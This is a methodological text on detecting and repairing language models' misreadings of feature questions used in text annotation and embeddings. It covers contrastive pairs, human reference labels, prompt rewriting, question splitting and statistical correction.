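Reversing a feature question also doesn't reveal whether the model misreads it. If a model takes "math research" to mean "mathematical content", its answers will still reverse when the question becomes "Is the text about something other than math research?" The reversal shows that the model noticed the change in the question, but the answers would reverse under either reading.

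### How to build the pairs

The author should first write down the intended question and one rival question, then look for an edit that changes the answer to only one of them. For example, replacing "pain" with "regret" changes the answer about physical sensation but not the answer about feelings in general. If the edit also makes a calm sentence dramatic, the model might be responding to the drama.

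If the text whose correct answer is yes is always the longer one in its pair, a model that tends to answer yes for longer texts will pass the test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* required each edited sentence to stay within 10% of the original's length. Making the yes text the longer one in about half of the pairs also helps.

The pairs should resemble the texts in the collection. Pairs for the brain study should be snippets of about ten words from a spoken story, because a model's failure on a polished paragraph might not predict how it handles those snippets. Gardner and colleagues give the same advice, and add that authors should write their edits without looking at a model's answers. Otherwise the test will focus on that model's peculiarities.

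The two texts of a pair should go to the model in separate prompts. Mamaev and colleagues sent texts to Claude Sonnet 5 in batches of up to 50, and for short claims that might be fake news, it often gave the whole batch the same label. When they resent one batch with the same instructions, all 50 labels changed.

The most important step is to have people decide the right answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, one language model wrote the edits and another checked them for problems such as altered facts. Three people then independently labeled all 478 pairs. They saw the two sentences in random order next to the evidence, without being told which was the edit, and decided which sentence, if either, claimed too much. The study tested models from different families than the ones that wrote and checked the pairs.

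The annotators' labels supported 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to change the answer. Nearly half of the 42 failures were edits that turned a single observation into a general property. The annotators mostly agreed with one another about these, and they often agreed that the edit had not changed the claim.

The supposedly harmless edits did worse, with only 96 of 190 surviving. Of the 94 failures, 92 were edits that either made a sentence longer or added a description of something the sentence had already named. At first, the model that wrote the longer versions used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim about how widely people accept the result. The researchers blocked these phrases, but the annotators still disagreed. In one batch of 46 pairs, one annotator thought most of the added descriptions changed what the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought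 so.

The researchers dropped both types, so S covers only changes in format, formality and word order. Length is one of the best-known influences on language-model judges, and S might have been lower if it had included length.

If people disagree in this way about whether "his heart sank" describes a physical sensation, the author has to decide what the question covers before using the phrase in a pair.

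### Why a language model should not approve the pairs

Using a language model to filter out bad pairs saves time but tends to remove the pairs that would have exposed a misreading. Suppose GPT-4o-mini classifies regret as a physical sensation. If the author uses it to check whether the sentences about pain and regret have opposite answers, its output will be no, and the author will discard a good pair.

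*A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports a similar case. An earlier version of the procedure required the checking model to confirm that each edit made the claim go further. In one check, the model rejected all 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but judging that it did not matter. The final version recorded the model's verdict but did not use it to filter pairs.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured the effect on grammar tests. A *minimal pair* in these tests is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. The researchers used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each judged by 12. Their main filter, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated every sentence separately and flagged a pair unless it rated the supposedly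 acceptable sentence higher.

Tang and Qu then tested ten other language models on the pairs that most people had judged as the authors intended. These models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that Gemini had flagged than on the rest. Removing all the flagged pairs from the tests raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. Six other ways of filtering with language models also flagged pairs that were especially hard for the ten models. In a replication on Dutch pairs, the models scored 13.4 points lower on the flagged pairs, and removing those pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal.

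Pairs that people disagree on are also harder than average for models, so human filtering raises scores too. On the English and Dutch tests, the average score was about the same after either kind of filtering. On the much larger French test, it was 3.4 points higher after filtering with Gemini.

When the language models chose the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time. Despite this high agreement, they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer most people did not support, while a single person found 47%.

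The ten models had at most 9 billion parameters, and grammar is a different task from answering feature questions, but the mechanism Tang and Qu suggest would apply to both. Models that learned from similar texts may share preferences, so one model's objections tend to coincide with another's mistakes. The problem could be worse for feature questions, because the same model might write the question, answer it and approve the test. Tang and Qu recommend that people review flagged pairs instead of deleting them. A model can save work by drafting edits, as long as people decide which ones to keep.

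### Using pairs and spot-checks together

Contrastive pairs help identify which question a model is answering, but a random sample is needed to estimate how often a misreading changes the answer. If a model reliably follows a rival reading, its error rate in a collection is the share of texts for which the two readings give different answers. That share is 30% in the imaginary collection of 1,000 texts and zero in the collection of mathematics papers and restaurant reviews. The model would answer a set of contrastive pairs the same way in both cases, so the percentage of pairs it gets wrong is not an error rate for either collection.

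Contrastive pairs are especially good at showing that a model reads a question too narrowly, which small random samples often miss. If an author suspects that the model recognizes physical sensations only when the word "felt" appears, they can test this within minutes by writing ten sentences that describe sensations without that word, such as "The cold bit through her gloves".

The time needed to write contrastive pairs depends on the number of questions. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edit for most of their tests. At that rate, writing ten pairs for each of the 29 questions on the brain study's short list would take roughly 5 to 15 hours, plus the time other people need to label them. The full list of 674 questions would take between 110 and 340 hours.

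A small spot-check is often a good first step, and a few pairs can then test any rival reading it suggests. The pairs may also reveal a misreading that the spot-check missed. If so, the author can search the collection for the kind of text that caused it and count the results. If there are almost none, the question may be safe to use on this collection, but the pairs are worth keeping for the next collection or model. They should stay out of the prompt, because a pair whose answers appear there can no longer test the model.

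## Rewriting, splitting or renaming the question

Suppose a spot-check and some contrastive pairs have shown that a model answers "Does this contain quantitative content?" when the author meant "Is the text about math research?" The author can rewrite the question, add examples to the prompt, split the question into simpler ones, or keep the answers and rename the question to match them. The best choice depends largely on why the model went wrong.

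To find the cause, Tai and Li read five disputed texts alongside the written rule, the model's answer and the reference label. If five don't settle it, they read up to ten. They consider whether the model made a mistake, the rule is vague, the concept is undecided, or the reference label is wrong because the rule supports the model's answer. New wording may not help much when the model has misapplied a clear rule. Tai and Li rewrite a rule only when the same fault appears in most of the texts they read.

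They tried this on the Pakistan codebook and on one that sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or only describes the outcome. In both cases, the rewritten rules reduced the targeted errors on texts that had not been used to diagnose them. Some rewrites helped both models tested, Llama and Gemma, while others helped only one.

The summit codebook also shows how much of a definition can remain unwritten. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook, as a model does, reached about 0.43.

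### Writing out the definition

A fuller version of the math question might be "Does the text present a new mathematical result, such as a theorem or a proof? Answer no if it only uses mathematics to study something else, as a chemistry paper might." Rewriting the question works best when the original wording was ambiguous.

Fang and colleagues asked a language model to score how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, without defining "specific". The model scored seven of ten conversations one point higher than the experts did, and alpha was 0.222. Its explanation for one of these scores described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", so the model was apparently also giving credit for the other two qualities. After several revisions of the prompt, alpha rose to 0.894. Ten conversations are very few, though, and revising a prompt to remove known disagreements makes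 it look better than it is.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a larger test, on whether each of 100 texts discusses an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers replaced a thin codebook with one that had clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, several of them at 0.54 to 0.64. But two older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The human coders were the researchers who had written the new rules, which probably helped them agree, and more consistent human labels would by themselves raise the models' scores somewhat. Even so, the study is a good reason to try a fuller definition with a capable model, and to be careful with a small, older one.

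Definitions don't always help. Mishra and colleagues compared prompts that contained category names alone, names with definitions, and names with both definitions and labeled examples. The table gives F1 scores on the three collections that Halterman and Keith had used.

| Model and collection | Names only | With definitions | With definitions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Pakistan | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
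| Mistral-7B, American protests | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Pakistan | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, American protests | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Definitions raised F1 by about 0.1 on the Pakistan reports but did not help on the American protests, perhaps because the models relied on everyday category names such as "rally" and "march". If so, adding a definition after the phrase "math research" might change little, and dropping the phrase and asking directly about new theorems and proofs may work better. Tai and Li test for misleading names by replacing every category name with a code such as L001. If a category's F1 goes up, its name was probably misleading. But the small models that Halterman and Keith tested did worse without meaningful names.

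Longer definitions also cost money, and Halterman and Keith point out that models handle long prompts less well. A hundred-word definition for each of the 674 brain-study questions would add 67,400 words for every text. Full definitions are therefore most practical for a short list of questions, or for the few that a check has found faulty.

A rewrite can also change the answers for reasons unrelated to the definition. When Camuffo and colleagues rearranged the clauses of their question about two business descriptions, without intending to change its meaning, the answers shifted by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. They tested only one pair of descriptions, but the result shows that a change in answers after a rewrite is not evidence that the misreading is fixed.

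### Adding examples to the prompt

If the model still misreads a clearly worded question, the natural next step is to add examples. For the math question, these could be a chemistry paper full of equations, labeled no, and a mathematics abstract without symbols, labeled yes.

The gains from examples in the table above are large for two of the three collections, but they required thousands of human-labeled texts. For each new text, Mishra and colleagues searched this labeled set for the 8 to 20 most similar texts and put those in the prompt. Much of the benefit came from the labels of these neighbors. On the Pakistan reports and the manifestos, giving each text the most common label among its neighbors, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement over definitions alone. Randomly chosen examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons. The experiment did not test a small,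 fixed set of contrastive examples, which is what someone writing a feature question could realistically provide, so how much such a set would help is still unknown.

In their test with swapped definitions, Mistral's F1, scored by the new definitions, was about 0.02 when the examples in the prompt kept their old labels. When they relabeled the same examples to match, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the collection. An author who tightens a question but leaves the old examples in the prompt may therefore see almost no change.

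Images provide a more direct test of whether examples clarify a concept. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge whether bird photographs showed attributes such as a particular belly color. For each of 293 attributes, it judged 25 photographs twice, once with only the attribute's name and once after seeing 25 reference photographs that had the attribute. Its accuracy against human labels rose from 65.91% to 69.46% with the reference photographs.

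The gain is real but small, and the human labels limit how large it could have been. One non-expert had labeled each attribute, and some attributes, such as a red belly and a rufous one, are hard to tell apart. All the reference photographs were positive examples, so they didn't show the model what to leave out. We can't tell from the overall accuracies whether the photographs corrected consistent misreadings or just reduced scattered mistakes.

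Showing the model one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised accuracy further, to 74.00%, a bigger improvement than the reference photographs gave, but it requires 25 times as many calls. An author whose prompts each contain many texts should probably try smaller batches before concluding that the model misunderstands the question.

De Santis and colleagues also tested the effect of bad examples by replacing 5 of the 25 reference photographs with birds that lacked the attribute but shared some other one. The model then wrongly answered yes for 23.2% of new photographs with that other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. They conclude that the contamination had no meaningful effect. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 293 contaminated test photographs, an increase of up to about 8 percentage points would also fit the data.

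Fine-tuning on human labels is a stronger form of teaching by example, but it needs far more labels than most people who write question lists can collect.

### Splitting the question

Some questions combine several conditions, and the model may overlook one of them. "Math research" requires that a text contain mathematics of a certain kind and that the work be new. The author could ask about these separately:

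- Does the text state or prove a theorem?
- Does the text report new research?

The combined answer is yes only if both answers are yes. In the imaginary collection, suppose 100 of the 300 other quantitative texts are math textbook chapters and 200 are chemistry papers.

| Kind of text | Number | Theorem? | New research? | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math research | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Math textbooks | 100 | Yes | No | No |
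| Chemistry papers | 200 | No | Yes | No |
| Neither | 600 | No | No | No |

If the model reads both parts correctly and flips 2% of its answers independently, the combined answer is yes for about 96 of the 100 math papers and about 6 other texts. It has a correlation of 0.94 with the intended answer, compared with 0.39 for the misread question.

The author has to calculate the combined answer and store it as its own entry. If the vector contains only the two parts, a linear model can only take a weighted sum of them, which cannot express the requirement that both hold. Even with no flips, the best weighted sum explains only 58% of the variance in the intended answer here, while the combined entry explains all of it.

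Parts taken from the definition of the concept are more likely to work on a new collection than parts chosen because they happen to sort the current one. For example, "quantitative content, but no measurements" might sort the current collection correctly, but it would wrongly accept theoretical economics papers.

Each added condition also makes the model more likely to miss a true case. If it flips its answer to each of five conditions 2% of the time, the combined answer would miss about 10% of the texts that should get a yes. Camuffo and colleagues warn of a related problem in step-by-step procedures, where a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. They suggest asking the parts both separately and together to see whether one answer affects another.

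There is less evidence for splitting than for definitions or examples. The best evidence for it is Rodrigues's re-scoring of the trip-planning agents, where an apparent effect disappeared after separate questions asked whether an agent asserted a false value and whether it reported someone else's. But Halterman and Keith's preliminary attempt to ask about one category at a time did not improve accuracy. The model can also misread one of the new questions, for example by counting any calculated quantity as a "theorem". Splitting then only moves the problem, although the narrower question is easier to check than the original.

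### Renaming the answers

The simplest repair is to change the label from "math research" to "quantitative content" without changing any of the numbers. In the example with 2% flips, the entry then matches its label for 98% of texts. The new label changes no predictions, but it keeps a researcher who reads the weights from mistaking an effect of numbers and notation for an effect of math research.

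Renaming works when the question the model actually answers is stable, easy to state and worth having on the list. If the model responds to a mixture of cues that no short question describes, renaming works poorly. The new name is only a hypothesis about what the model does, so it needs its own reference labels. A person answers the new question, such as "Does this contain quantitative content?", for new texts, and the question's author compares those answers with the model's.

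Renaming the question doesn't recover the missing information, but it makes the gap visible. Someone looking through the list, or a filter that removes near-duplicates, will no longer find a question about math research. The author can then add the intended question separately, rewritten or split, because the old wording would produce the same answers.

Having both entries helps interpretation because the researcher can distinguish cases that they could not tell apart with only the misread question. If a library catalog depends on whether a text is math research, a linear model can give nearly all the weight to that entry and almost none to quantitative content. If a brain area responds to numbers and notation, the weights should be reversed.

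### Correcting an average

Sometimes a researcher needs only a figure for the whole collection, such as the share of texts about math research. *Prediction-powered inference* can correct such a figure without changing any of the model's answers. The researcher averages the answers over all N texts, then measures the average error on a random sample of n texts with reference labels, and subtracts it:

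estimate = (1/N) Σ aᵢ − (1/n) Σ (aⱼ − zⱼ).

In the imaginary collection, ignoring flips, the model answers yes for 40% of the texts. A typical random sample of 100 contains 30 quantitative texts outside math, so the model's average error is 0.30, and the estimate is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, which is the correct share.

The estimate is right on average for any model, however bad, but its precision depends on the model. By the formula that Halterman and Keith give, the 95% margin of error is

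1.96 × √(variance of the answers/N + variance of the errors/n).

With variances of 0.24 and 0.21, the margin of error is 9.5 percentage points. The 100 reference labels alone also give an estimate of 10%, with a margin of only 5.9 points. This model misreads the question so badly that the researcher would do better to ignore its answers. If the model read the question correctly and flipped 2% of its answers, the margin would be 3.4 points, and the correction would be well worthwhile.

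No text's entry in the vector changes, so the 300 quantitative texts outside math still have a 1. Subtracting the average error from every entry would not help either. Texts with a yes would get 0.70 and the others −0.30, which average 0.10, but the correlation with the intended answer would still be 0.41. The correction fixes the collection's average but does not restore coverage, so a search for math papers would still return the chemistry papers.

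Related methods correct regression weights. In a question-based embedding, the model's answers are the predictors, and not every tool can correct errors in predictors. According to the software overview by Fang and colleagues, the Python package ppi_py corrects errors in the outcome, while the R package dsl can also correct errors in predictors. A corrected weight describes how the intended property relates to the outcome, but researchers cannot use it to identify which new texts have that property.

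### When the reference labels share the fault

All these corrections assume that the reference labels answer the intended question. Halterman and Keith simulated what happens when they don't. In each of 250 runs, they generated 10,000 imaginary documents, in which a peaceful protest raised an outcome by 1 and a violent event lowered it by 5. The goal was to estimate the effect of peaceful protests. Under the complete definition, annotators left out violent events. The incomplete definition did not mention violence, so both the experts and the model counted violent events as protests. Halterman and Keith then applied design-based supervised learning, the method behind the dsl package, using expert labels for 1,000 documents.

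The corrected estimates centered on the true effect when the definition was complete, and a more accurate model made them less spread out. When the definition was incomplete, they were biased at every level of model accuracy. In the published settings, about 14.4% of documents describe peaceful protests and 5% violent events, so the average effect among everything labeled a protest is (0.144 × 1 − 0.05 × 5)/0.194, or about −0.55. A researcher would conclude that protests lower the outcome, even though peaceful protests raise it.

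The simulation used no real texts or models, and a milder effect of violence would have produced a smaller bias. But the same reasoning applies to real texts and models. A better model only follows the incomplete definition more closely, and the correction moves the estimate toward the experts' labels, which contain the same mistake.

Halterman and Keith also consider a case where the model gets the incomplete definition but the experts label the intended concept, and there the correction works. An author who knows what "math research" was supposed to mean and labels the sample accordingly is in the same position. Halterman and Keith still advise against keeping the definition only in the expert's head, because nobody else could reproduce the labels.

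When the author cannot decide about some texts, a range shows that uncertainty better than a single figure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes calculating the average twice, counting all undecided texts first as no and then as yes. If 100 of the 1,000 texts are clearly math research and another 20 are undecided statistics papers, the share of math research is between 10% and 12%.

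### Testing the repair

A repaired question needs contrastive pairs and a sample of texts that the author has not used before. Fang and colleagues suggest dividing the labeled texts in advance: 10% to 20% for revising the prompt, 40% to 60% for choosing among the finished versions, and 20% to 30% for a final test. For a single feature question, two sets may be enough, one for revising and one for testing, as long as the author doesn't revise the question after seeing the test results.

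The test should cover mistakes in both directions, because a rewrite can overcorrect. If the new wording requires a proof, the model may stop answering yes for chemistry papers but also start rejecting math papers that report a conjecture or a large computation. If small classifiers replace the language model, the author also has to collect new answers and retrain the classifier for that question.

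The author can then measure the shortfall against the opaque embedding again, using the same texts, the same type of linear model and the same target. In the catalog example, predictions from the embedding correlated with the catalog at 0.90, and predictions from the questions at 0.39. If the model now reads the math question correctly and flips 2% of its answers, the questions also reach 0.90. Together with good results on the new pairs, eliminating the shortfall would be strong evidence that the misread question had been hiding the gap.

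A smaller shortfall is much weaker evidence without the pairs, because answers can be useful without matching their label. De Santis and colleagues showed this by replacing the names of bird attributes with nonsense phrases such as "bird pizza", having a model label photographs for these, and training classifiers on the results. In their own system, real concepts identified the species better than nonsense ones when each prediction relied on about three to five concepts, but the two did about equally well with ten or more. Their continuous scores for photographs can carry more hidden information than yes/no answers, but it is still easy to take the same precaution by measuring the shortfall with only a few questions at a time and checking whether an unrelated extra question reduces it just as much.

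If the target depends on quantitative content, successfully fixing the question can increase the shortfall, unless the author keeps the old answers under their new name.

If the shortfall doesn't change, the repair may have failed, and testing the model on the pairs and the new sample should show whether it did. If the model passes both tests, the target may not depend on math research, or some other missing property may account for most of the gap. Other questions may also have been compensating for the misreading, as the question about measurements did in the catalog example. Repairing the math question there would not change the prediction, but the weight on measurements should move from −1 to about 0.
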